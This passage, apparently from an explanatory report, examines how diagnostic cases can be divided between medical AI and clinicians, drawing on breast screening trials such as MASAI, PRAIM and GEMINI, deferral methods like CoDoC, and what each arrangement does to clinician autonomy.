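The AI should close the first case and the radiologist should read the third. In the second, the radiologist would do less harm than the AI, and the case goes to the AI only because her time is limited. She could spend those minutes on women with a much higher chance of cancer, so ignoring the limits on her time also harms patients, though some people will object to weighing her minutes against a missed cancer.

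The answer also depends on how much weight false alarms get. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI alone would miss the fewest cancers, but would cause 4,097 false alarms, add 1.35 million Singapore dollars to total costs, and be worse value than AI-assisted reading.

### Letting the AI's score decide

No clinic knows the expected harm for each patient, so researchers estimate it from the AI's own score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small program that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. Based on the AI's score for an image, CoDoC either accepts the AI's answer or *defers*, which means handing the case to clinicians who read the image without AI.

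CoDoC learns from past cases for which three things are known: the AI's score, the clinician's conclusion and whether the patient had the disease. Suppose the AI calls every image with a score below 0.5 normal. For an image with a score of 0.3, deferring might catch a disease that the AI would miss, but might also cause a false alarm. CoDoC in effect defers when:

λ × (share of all diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician would flag) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician would flag)

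The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. If the two shares are 2% and 1%, CoDoC defers to the clinician when λ is 0.5 but not when it is 0.3. For scores above 0.5, the comparison reverses, because the clinician can either prevent a false alarm or wrongly clear someone with the disease.

Dvijotham and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England:

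| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC matched the sensitivity of double reading and cut false alarms by about a fifth (the paper's abstract gives 25%), although the AI alone missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than double reading did. The sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram.

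A similar method, *decision referral*, uses two thresholds. The AI closes mammograms below the lower threshold as normal and flags those above the upper threshold as suspicious. Radiologists read the rest without seeing the AI's output. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this on mammograms from two German sites that supplied no training data. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for an average radiologist. Decision referral raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point, and the AI correctly closed 63% of examinations.

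The AI can improve the radiologists' results in this way, even though it was less accurate overall, because it made most of its mistakes on mammograms with middling scores, which it did not decide. On mammograms with very high or very low scores, it was more accurate than the radiologists. However, the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every AI decision. It also left out interval cancers, so it couldn't count cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

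### Why confidence can mislead

The score can't always identify cases that a clinician would judge better. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, with five commercial programs that select people for a tuberculosis test. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the programs but did not improve the two most accurate. Even when the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, which would normally inflate its results, it barely improved on those two. Both programs were much better than the radiologists overall. The radiologists were still right about some patients whom the programs got wrong, but the score could not identify those patients.

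A high confidence score can also be wrong. A *calibrated* AI that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, but Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks are often overconfident. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) describes a model for detecting patients' additional illnesses that gave many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, so deferring only the uncertain cases did not help. Liu and colleagues instead trained an algorithm to choose which patients to defer, using uncertainty as one of its inputs. This raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 17%.

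Software updates can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If women with a score of 10 get extra readers, an update would therefore change which women get them. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers, so most of those women would get no extra reader.

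Whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate can also change during a consultation. *DoC* (2026) compared an AI system with one emergency-trained clinician on 60 emergency conversations. After 30% of the conversation, the AI's diagnosis was correct in 70.0% of cases and the clinician's in 61.7%. By the end, the AI was correct in 80.0% and the clinician in 90.0%. A rule that assigned cases based on early accuracy would have given the AI cases that this clinician ended up diagnosing more accurately, though the study doesn't show how other clinicians would compare.

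Some systems explain why they defer. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that hands uncertain cases to a clinician, along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. This may save her time, but she no longer starts with an independent view.

### The York criteria

Jia and colleagues, a group led from the University of York, treat the AI's confidence as one of six factors that should decide where a case goes:

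- **Type of task.** Reading images is more suitable than intensive care, where patients' conditions change quickly.
- **Clinical context.** The patient's history, symptoms and other results may contradict the AI.
- **Criticality.** A clinician should see cases where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, even if the AI is confident.
- **Confidence.** The score must first be shown to track accuracy.
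- **The AI's known weaknesses.** Cases of a kind that the AI often gets wrong go to a clinician.
- **Clinicians' known weaknesses.** Cases of a kind that clinicians often get wrong get support from the AI.

They apply the criteria to COBIx, a program that classifies bowel biopsies as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, would get every blurred slide, every sample containing the wrong tissue, and biopsies from patients who might have graft-versus-host disease, a transplant complication that COBIx was not trained to recognise. If COBIx classifies a biopsy as abnormal with high confidence, a pathologist would review it alongside the program's output. If its confidence is low, the pathologist would read the biopsy and could ask to see the prediction.

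COBIx would report a biopsy on its own only if it was confident that the tissue was normal and the endoscopist had seen nothing abnormal. The second condition adds a safeguard that a confidence score can't, because the endoscopist looked at the bowel itself and not at the slide. Only 30% to 40% of large bowel biopsies are normal, and this condition further reduces the AI's share of the work by excluding those from patients with an abnormal endoscopy.

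The criteria are a checklist, so each hospital would still have to turn them into thresholds and decide what to do when the criteria conflict. Jia and colleagues illustrate how the arrangement would work but don't test it on patients. Two of the researchers co-founded the pathology company Histofy, and a third has worked for it.

### The case for separate roles

Case allocation is one of three models in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* by Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist. They argue that AI and radiologists should have separate tasks instead of combining their judgements on the same one. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the models:

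- **AI first.** The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the image, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour dividing cases between AI and clinicians, mainly because combining AI and clinician judgements has had disappointing results. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. The experiment with 227 radiologists described earlier, which Rajpurkar worked on, supports this. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a rule he drew from the experiment, under which the AI reads the cases it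 is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

That rule would avoid some of the harm from distracting or misleading AI output. But it would not help a clinician who is confident and wrong, which is the mistake Penda's automatic checks in Kenya were meant to catch.

Separate tasks don't guarantee independent judgements either. If the AI's summary of a record omits a previous cancer, the radiologist may interpret the image differently. According to Carey, Rajpurkar and Topol accept that software must become much better at handling clinical context before radiology can widely use the AI-first model. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that they also expect the boundaries between the models to "often blur" in practice, and identifies Rajpurkar as a co-founder of a2z Radiology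 AI.

There is evidence that combining the judgement of AI and clinicians often gives disappointing results. This is a reason to test separating their roles, but it doesn't show that separation works better. MASAI, the best trial of using AI scores to allocate readers, did not keep the roles separate.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, a radiologist read every mammogram, and only those with the top AI score of 10 got a second reader. Radiologists saw the AI's marks on the higher-risk mammograms. Sossavi and colleagues report that radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk by default, except for obvious false alarms.

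The results in this table come from Gommers and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
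| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 1.20 times as high, so AI-supported reading met their criterion.

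In an interim analysis, the arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. The largest possible reduction was about half, since every mammogram still had at least one reader.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding harmless cancers can also raise it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two-year follow-up, or never. Adding 65 harmless cancers to the comparison group's screening results would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%.

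Evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for carcinomas in situ, which are more likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer, because cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

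Public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI. Random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than the simulations, but it tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, calls for a randomised trial in a second health system. It also found that the accuracy of AI alone varied so much between studies that a screening programme would need local testing before assuming the average applies to it.

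### PRAIM: sorting every case but closing none

PRAIM, the German study behind Vara's certificate, examined a version of decision referral in which radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted her to look again. She had already formed her own judgement, so the alert worked as a second opinion.

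The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts in this group and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI.

That adjustment was necessary because of how radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a useful zoom function. More of the women with cancer therefore ended up in the comparison group. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis and weight the data to make the groups comparable:

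| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was higher with AI both before and after statistical adjustment. But recalls were clearly higher with AI before adjustment and slightly lower after it, so the finding that AI did not raise recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers checked the adjustment in several ways and found no sign of remaining bias.

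More than half of the extra cancers were carcinomas in situ, and chance could explain the smaller rise in invasive cancers. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra detection helps women. Some of PRAIM's authors worked for Vara.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Leaving these mammograms unread appears to miss few cancers because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 among the 154,891 tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such mammograms, or one in 4,300. The cancer counts are small and the groups differed, but the tag may have made radiologists look less carefully. If so,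 the calculation underestimates how many cancers would be missed.

PRAIM also shows why the share of cases closed overstates the time saved, as Jia and colleagues warn. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. Closing the 59.4% of mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group would therefore have saved only about 46% of reading time.

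### One AI system in 17 arrangements

MASAI and PRAIM used different software in different countries, so comparing them can't show how much the arrangement itself matters. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 ways of using the same AI system, Mia, for the same 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland.

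Only one of the 17 arrangements ran live. Two radiologists or other trained readers judged every mammogram without seeing Mia's output, and a third settled disagreements. If the readers decided not to recall a woman Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with Mia's marks. They reviewed 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

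The researchers used Mia's stored results to simulate the other arrangements. In some, Mia replaced the second reader, but only when Mia and the first reader both judged the mammogram normal. The main arrangement, chosen in advance, combined this simulated replacement with the live extra read.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Human readings | Live or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
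| Extra AI read after double reading | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% | Live |
| AI replaces the second reader on agreed negatives | No change | −12.2% | −37% | Simulated |
| Both of these combined | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% | Partly live |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% | Simulated |

The same AI system therefore added work or removed more than a third of it, depending on how the programme used it. When the AI replaces the second reader on mammograms that it and the first reader both judge negative, recalls fall because the second reader can no longer raise a false alarm. This could also miss cancers that only the second reader would have found. The simulation missed none of the 106 cancers, but with so few cancers, the true loss could be almost 3%.

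The threshold also mattered. Three other combinations raised detection by 8.5% to 9.4%, lowered recalls by 2.9% to 5.6% and saved 33% to 36% of readings, but each missed at least one cancer that the main arrangement found. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, suggests also matching the threshold to the human readers. A more sensitive AI may work better with a specialist who rarely raises false alarms but misses subtle disease.

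The workload figures are based on one person reviewing each mammogram flagged only by Mia, but in the live study two or three people did. With that many reviewers, the extra read would have added about 12% to 18% to the workload instead of 6%, and the main arrangement would have saved 19% to 25% instead of 31%. However, 63% of the extra reviews took under 30 seconds. Readers often dismissed Mia's flag because the same feature appeared unchanged on an earlier mammogram, which Mia did not use.

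The simulations couldn't show how readers would behave if they knew Mia might be the only other reader. Mia could not read about 10% of the mammograms sent to it, so the saving across a whole programme would be smaller. A computer fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. The researchers don't yet have data on interval cancers.

Some of the authors worked for Kheiron, which makes Mia, or for DeepHealth. To limit the companies' influence, the researchers specified all 17 arrangements in advance and analysed the data where Kheiron could not access it.

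### Thirteen studies compared

Sossavi and colleagues' meta-analysis of 13 studies, covering about 1.03 million screening examinations, also found that results varied by arrangement. Overall, AI changed neither detection nor recalls. The figures below compare each arrangement with conventional reading, and 1.00 means no difference.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected (95% interval) | Women recalled (95% interval) | Initial readings |
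|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts cases | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 70% fewer |
| AI replaces one of two readers | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Usually 50% fewer |
| Radiologists see AI marks | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

The first row includes rule-out, decision referral and an early analysis of MASAI. According to the review's summary, the approaches in this row reduced readings by 44% to 70%, but one of the studies it lists reduced them by only 19%.

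Sorting looks best in this comparison, but most of these studies were simulations on old records, and researchers usually chose thresholds that would preserve detection. Detection therefore stayed the same partly because of the study design. Only seven of the 13 studies used cancer registries to look for cancers missed at screening.

Replacing a reader had less consistent effects because AI and radiologists often disagree, and someone has to settle those disagreements. The number of cases needing arbitration rose by 305% in one simulation but fell by 21% in ScreenTrustCAD, which tested the arrangement on current patients. GEMINI's replacement rule largely avoids this problem by sending the mammogram to the usual second reader when Mia and the first reader disagree. A third reader is needed only if the two humans disagree.

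Replacing a reader can also raise detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated using Google's AI as the second reader in the NHS and found 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time. Because the same basic arrangement can produce such different results, a programme has to consider its threshold, its arbitration rule and how often its own readers disagree with the software, as well as the pooled averages.

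### Beyond breast screening

Breast screening in Europe is unusually well suited to sharing out cases, because every mammogram normally has two readers. MASAI and GEMINI saved work by removing the second reader from some cases, and every case still had at least one. Most diagnoses involve only one clinician, so a hospital can save readings only by leaving some patients without a clinician's reading.

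Dvijotham and colleagues simulated the use of CoDoC in US mammography, where one radiologist usually reads each image. CoDoC kept sensitivity at 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and removed 53% of human readings. But only about 30 women in the test had cancer, far too few to show that closing cases without a radiologist is safe.

Breast cancer is also much rarer in screening than in a clinic for breast lumps. An AI that closed 5% of the cases with cancer would miss four of the 80 cancers among 10,000 screened women, but 100 of the 2,000 cancers in the earlier clinic example. The clinic would need a much stricter threshold, so the AI would close far fewer cases.

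Reading a screening mammogram also involves one main question, whether the woman might have cancer. A chest X-ray or a patient with stomach pain can raise dozens of questions, and the AI may be better than the clinician on some and worse on others. This can happen even within a narrow task. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging how much liver scarring a patient has. The AI was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. In tests on stored scans, dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

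An allocation rule needs past cases with known outcomes, which are also easier to get in screening than in general practice. Screening programmes invite the same women every few years, and cancer registries record many of the tumours that readers missed. In general practice, many patients get better or go elsewhere without anyone confirming what they had. A practice would therefore struggle to work out which patients its clinicians diagnose better than the AI does, and so which to leave to them.

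## What clinician autonomy is and what each arrangement does to it

Case allocation can make diagnoses more accurate partly by taking choices away from clinicians. When a score determines who reads a mammogram, the radiologist no longer chooses which cases to leave to the AI. Some radiologists would call this a loss of autonomy, while others would be glad to have one fewer decision to make. Clinicians have several kinds of autonomy, and an arrangement can take away one without affecting the others.

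Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, quote a textbook definition by the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress. It describes autonomy as self-rule, free from control by others and from limitations, such as poor understanding, that prevent a meaningful choice. Applied to diagnosis, *clinician autonomy* has four parts:

- *Authority to decide* means that the clinician's conclusion settles the diagnosis, and nobody can issue a different one over her objection.
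- *Independence in forming a judgement* means that she reaches a view from the evidence before someone else's conclusion can shape it.
- *Freedom to disagree without penalty* means that she can reject the AI's output without suffering for it, for instance through unpaid work, a worse performance rating or blame.
- *Say over which cases need a human* means that she, or clinicians acting for her department, can decide what the AI may handle alone.

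Patient autonomy is separate from clinician autonomy. Jensen and Bjerring give the example of an elderly woman who refuses to go to hospital. If she is capable of making that decision, her doctor has to respect it, however certain the doctor is of the diagnosis.

Job satisfaction is also different from autonomy. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) found that intensive care staff welcomed the idea of AI writing most of their records. Less paperwork might make a doctor happier without giving her any more control over diagnoses.

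Clinicians can have autonomy and still have to follow some rules. England requires two readers for every screening mammogram, and a radiologist who thinks one is enough still has to comply, but she remains free to decide what she sees in the images. A rule that made her recall every woman the AI flagged would reduce her autonomy much more.

### Full authority without independence

Suppose a radiologist has two hours to approve 120 AI-drafted chest X-ray reports, one minute for each. No report goes out without her approval, and she can rewrite any of them, so she has full authority over them. But to keep up, she reads each draft first and then glances at the image to check that it fits. One draft describes clear lungs, and she approves it without noticing a faint shadow behind the collarbone. If the draft had mentioned the shadow, she would have seen it and approved that version.

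If a clinician would have approved either of two different AI drafts, her approval is weak evidence about the patient. One test of her independence is therefore whether her conclusion would change if the AI's output were different but the image were the same. Some change is reasonable, because a good AI's output is evidence. But she can weigh that evidence only if she has a view of her own to compare it with.

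A clinician can also judge independently but lack the authority to decide alone. In Danish breast screening, according to Jensen and Bjerring, AI now commonly acts as the first reader, and its assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's. The human second reader's judgement is independent if she reads the mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but she cannot overrule that result alone. She could not overrule a colleague alone either. Double reading has always divided authority among clinicians, and part of that authority has now moved to software.

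### What each arrangement protects or weakens

Rule-out removes the clinician's authority over the cases the AI closes, along with any chance to disagree about them. She keeps most of her independence on the other cases, although she knows that the AI found none of them clearly normal. A department's radiologists still have a collective say in which cases are closed if they set the threshold and can lower it when they discover missed cancers. They have less say if the manufacturer's monitoring system sets it, as with Vara's software.

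How much say clinicians get may also depend on where they work. *The Wild West of Medicine* reports interviews with 22 practitioners in the US and UK who had experience governing AI in radiology. It found that hospitals' AI committees differed in membership and responsibilities.

Using AI as a second opinion protects the clinician's independence best, provided she records her view before seeing the AI's. Her authority depends on the rule for disagreements. She keeps it if she reviews the case and makes the final decision, and shares it if a colleague arbitrates. If a screening programme recalls every woman flagged by either reader, the clinician can recall a woman on her own but needs the AI's agreement to clear one. Pressure from managers, as at the Penda clinics in Kenya, can also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with the AI.

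With concurrent support, the clinician keeps her authority but sees the AI's marks while she is still forming a view. She doesn't always follow them, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier gave the AI's predictions too little weight. She may also be unsure how sceptical she should be. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Hogberg, 2024), a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, concludes that it remains unclear what kind of critical checking professionals should do.

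Under ratification, the clinician has full formal authority but less independence than under any other arrangement. Her freedom to reject the AI's diagnosis depends on how much time and how many extra appointments a rejection requires. At first, a clinician reviews every case, but she may have no say in when that ends. In Utah's pilots, for example, the state approves the move to the next stage.

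Under case allocation, autonomy varies from patient to patient. A radiologist has full independence on cases she reads without the AI's output and no role in cases the AI closes, so her influence over the allocation rule matters most. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study kept that influence because they chose when to use the software. In MASAI, the instruction to recall the highest-risk women by default narrowed radiologists' freedom to disagree.

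| Arrangement | Authority to decide | Independence | Freedom to disagree | Say over which cases need a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | Lost on closed cases | Largely kept on the remaining cases | No opportunity on closed cases | Passes to whoever sets the threshold |
| Second opinion | Kept, or shared with an arbiter or fixed rule | Protected if she records her view first | Depends on the work and pressure that follow | Usually not at issue, since a clinician judges each case |
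| Concurrent support | Kept | Weakened | Usually easy, but expectations may be unclear | Usually not at issue |
| Ratification | Kept on paper | Weakest | Depends on time, targets and the cost of refusing | Lost if others decide when review ends |
| Case allocation | Varies by case | Full on cases she reads without AI | Varies by case | Passes to the rule, unless clinicians set it or can override it |

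### What clinicians say about AI they haven't used

Most of the research on clinicians' views concerns hypothetical tools. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 interview, focus-group and observational studies, with 689 people interviewed and 402 in focus groups. Participants included patients, researchers and health leaders as well as clinicians. They discussed hypothetical AI in 31 of the studies and a tool in use in only 13.

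Whether clinicians accepted AI depended on autonomy, control and safety. They wanted a say in where, when and how it would be used, and the ability to reject its results. They disliked having it imposed on them, and one warned that "blanket introduction from on high" would make people suspicious. *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from Singapore, where most radiologists welcomed help with routine reading but did not want AI to replace their judgement.

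Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed 19 data scientists who build AI and interviewed 25 intensive care physicians and 36 nurses who would use it. The survey had three rounds, and after each one the data scientists saw the group's anonymous answers. Of the data scientists, 47% thought AI should not be used for diagnostic decisions even if it were technically able to help. Some worried about bias, and others thought using AI this way would take away the reason people become doctors.

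The clinicians disagreed. They all accepted AI support for diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision, and none expressed concern about losing status, though some may have been reluctant to admit this to an interviewer. They worried more that AI would standardise care. A nurse pointed out that one patient can feel fine at a blood pressure that makes another collapse.

Clinicians in these studies mostly asked for the final say, but a hospital can grant that and still give them only a minute per case. They worried about over-reliance on AI, though Kuo and colleagues found that they saw it mainly as a danger for novices. In the mammogram experiment, however, planted wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

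### Simulated patients

*How Clinicians Perceive Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Technologies in Diagnostic Decision Making* (Hah and Goldin, 2021) reports that AI assistance did not fit the way clinicians reason. The 114 participants were nurse practitioner students who had practised diagnosis with live people, mannequins and AI-assisted virtual patients. They felt positive about the AI sessions overall, but rated the AI's effect on their performance lower than that of the live sessions.

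This is weak evidence that AI hindered participants' reasoning, because the researchers measured what participants thought of their performance, not how well they diagnosed. Participants who used the AI also worked with a virtual patient instead of a live person, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI.

The Shared CAIRE project in England came closer to a real consultation, although it tested treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how 21 hospital doctors each saw three patients, played by actors, and decided whether to recommend insulin or a caesarean section. The "AI" was a mock-up whose outputs the researchers had written, and some of its recommendations contradicted clinical guidance. The doctors tried different versions and generally preferred one that showed relevant facts, such as the risk of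 a complication, without recommending a treatment.

Several doctors found it unsettling to disagree with the tool. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," said one. Lawton and colleagues warn of *algorithmic deference*, in which a clinician follows the AI against her better judgement, perhaps to protect herself from blame. She still has her own view but doesn't feel free to act on it, whereas in automation bias she loses independence because she believes the AI.

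The evidence for deference comes from what doctors said afterwards rather than from a count of how often they deferred. The pressure to defer was not always harmful. One doctor felt pushed towards starting insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes, but the AI's recommendation in that scenario agreed with clinical guidance.

Showing clinicians facts without a recommendation may not fully protect their independence either, since someone still selects the facts. One doctor described acting as a "vessel" for the tool's information in two consultations, one of which used the facts-only version.

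In another version, the AI talked to the patient and agreed on a treatment, and the doctor could either sign it off or call the patient in. Every doctor given this version called the patient in. That suggests they did not want to approve a decision they had not helped make, but an extra consultation was little trouble in a simulation. In a survey of 929 doctors that Lawton and colleagues cite, only 54% were confident that they could ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with.

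### Clinicians with real tools

Clinicians who have used diagnostic AI often overrule it when they disagree, a freedom that clinicians who have not used it ask for. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 clinicians, nine patients and five developers about software that interprets ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. Two English hospitals had tried the software in studies where clinicians still read every scan. When the clinicians disagreed with the software, they followed their own reading. Some described patients whose scans the software had classified as normal or low risk but who turned out to have serious heart disease. None recalled the software finding disease that they had missed.

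The software was probably better than it seemed to the clinicians. They ordered further tests when they suspected disease, which could confirm their suspicions, but they had less reason to test when only the software flagged it. They were therefore less likely to discover when the software had correctly flagged a case they had missed.

The software also affected their work in ways unrelated to who made the diagnosis. It rejected many images, so some clinicians scanned for longer to get better ones, which kept patients on the drug that puts the heart under stress for longer.

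Too much clinician independence can make an AI system useless. In a study reviewed by Kuo and colleagues, Lebovitz and colleagues interviewed 33 radiologists and observed three departments for more than 500 hours. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer engaged with the AI's results. Others dismissed the results, partly because they could not see the reasons for them and had no time to investigate. These radiologists kept their autonomy, but their patients did not benefit from the software.

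Danish research describes a more gradual adjustment. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed 14 radiographers and radiologists in 2022 and 2023 at two hospitals, one using AI to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and the other using it in breast screening. They concluded that AI had changed expertise rather than simply weakening it, because these professionals were learning when to trust, question or override the software. All 14 were decision-makers in their field at their hospital, so they may have had more say than most staff.

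INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* summarises another study of medical imaging in Danish hospitals. Clinicians often changed the order of their work to assess the image before consulting the AI, so that they still felt they were making the decision. In one department, staff noted where they and the AI disagreed and discussed the patterns together. The article gives no figures on how common either practice was, but it shows that clinicians can protect their independence if the software lets them choose when to see its output.

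Behaviour in the first months may not last, though. In the five-year study of lung scans, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive findings after the first year.

### Why protect clinicians' autonomy?

The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino argued in 1994 that doctors' autonomy matters in itself. As Jensen and Bjerring explain, he saw the relationship between doctor and patient as one of mutual obligation. Because the doctor is also a person, has expertise and belongs to a profession with its own ethics, she has a right to act on her judgement. On this view, forcing her to issue a diagnosis she believes is false wrongs her, even if the diagnosis turns out to be correct.

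But unlike a patient who refuses treatment, a doctor who insists on her own reading is deciding about someone else's body. If another arrangement would find more cancers, patients have little reason to accept worse care so that radiologists can exercise their judgement. Pellegrino's argument is more convincing if it is narrowed to the claim that a hospital may take cases away from a doctor but shouldn't make her sign a diagnosis she believes is wrong.

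Others value clinicians' autonomy only as far as it serves patients. That is a good reason to protect it where clinicians know things the AI doesn't, as when they watch a patient during a heart scan, but also a reason to limit it where patients do better when clinicians have less of it. At Penda, the fall in diagnostic errors became clear only after managers began pressing clinicians to respond to the AI's warnings.

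Jensen and Bjerring use Danish breast screening to argue against a rule that AI must always be subordinate to clinicians. They suggest the AI's role is acceptable there because radiologists are scarce, the work is standardised, and cancer screening and diagnosis are emotionally difficult for patients. However, routine use shows only that institutions accept a practice, not that it is right. Their case study also relies on policy and press documents, which may not reflect what radiologists and patients think.

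Leaving clinicians to their own discretion can also lead to what health services call *unwarranted variation*, meaning differences in care that patients' conditions and wishes don't explain. The NHS's 2019 long-term plan, which Lawton and colleagues quote, recommends decision support and AI partly to eliminate this variation. One of the heart-scan clinicians told Baillie and colleagues that after a day of looking at badly functioning hearts, "what you will think is normal" changes. Two patients with identical scans could then get different diagnoses because one came in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

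More consistent diagnoses are not necessarily more accurate, though. Suppose ten clinicians each miss 10% of cancers, but not the same ones, and an AI system also misses 10%. If all ten follow the AI, the variation disappears and the number of missed cancers stays the same. But if the AI misses a patient's cancer, seeing a different one of these doctors no longer helps.

This is also the main difficulty with valuing autonomy only for its results. Trials measure average results under the conditions at the time, but independent clinicians may matter most when those conditions change. A hospital might not discover that it needs them until a software update has gone wrong, and by then they might be out of practice.

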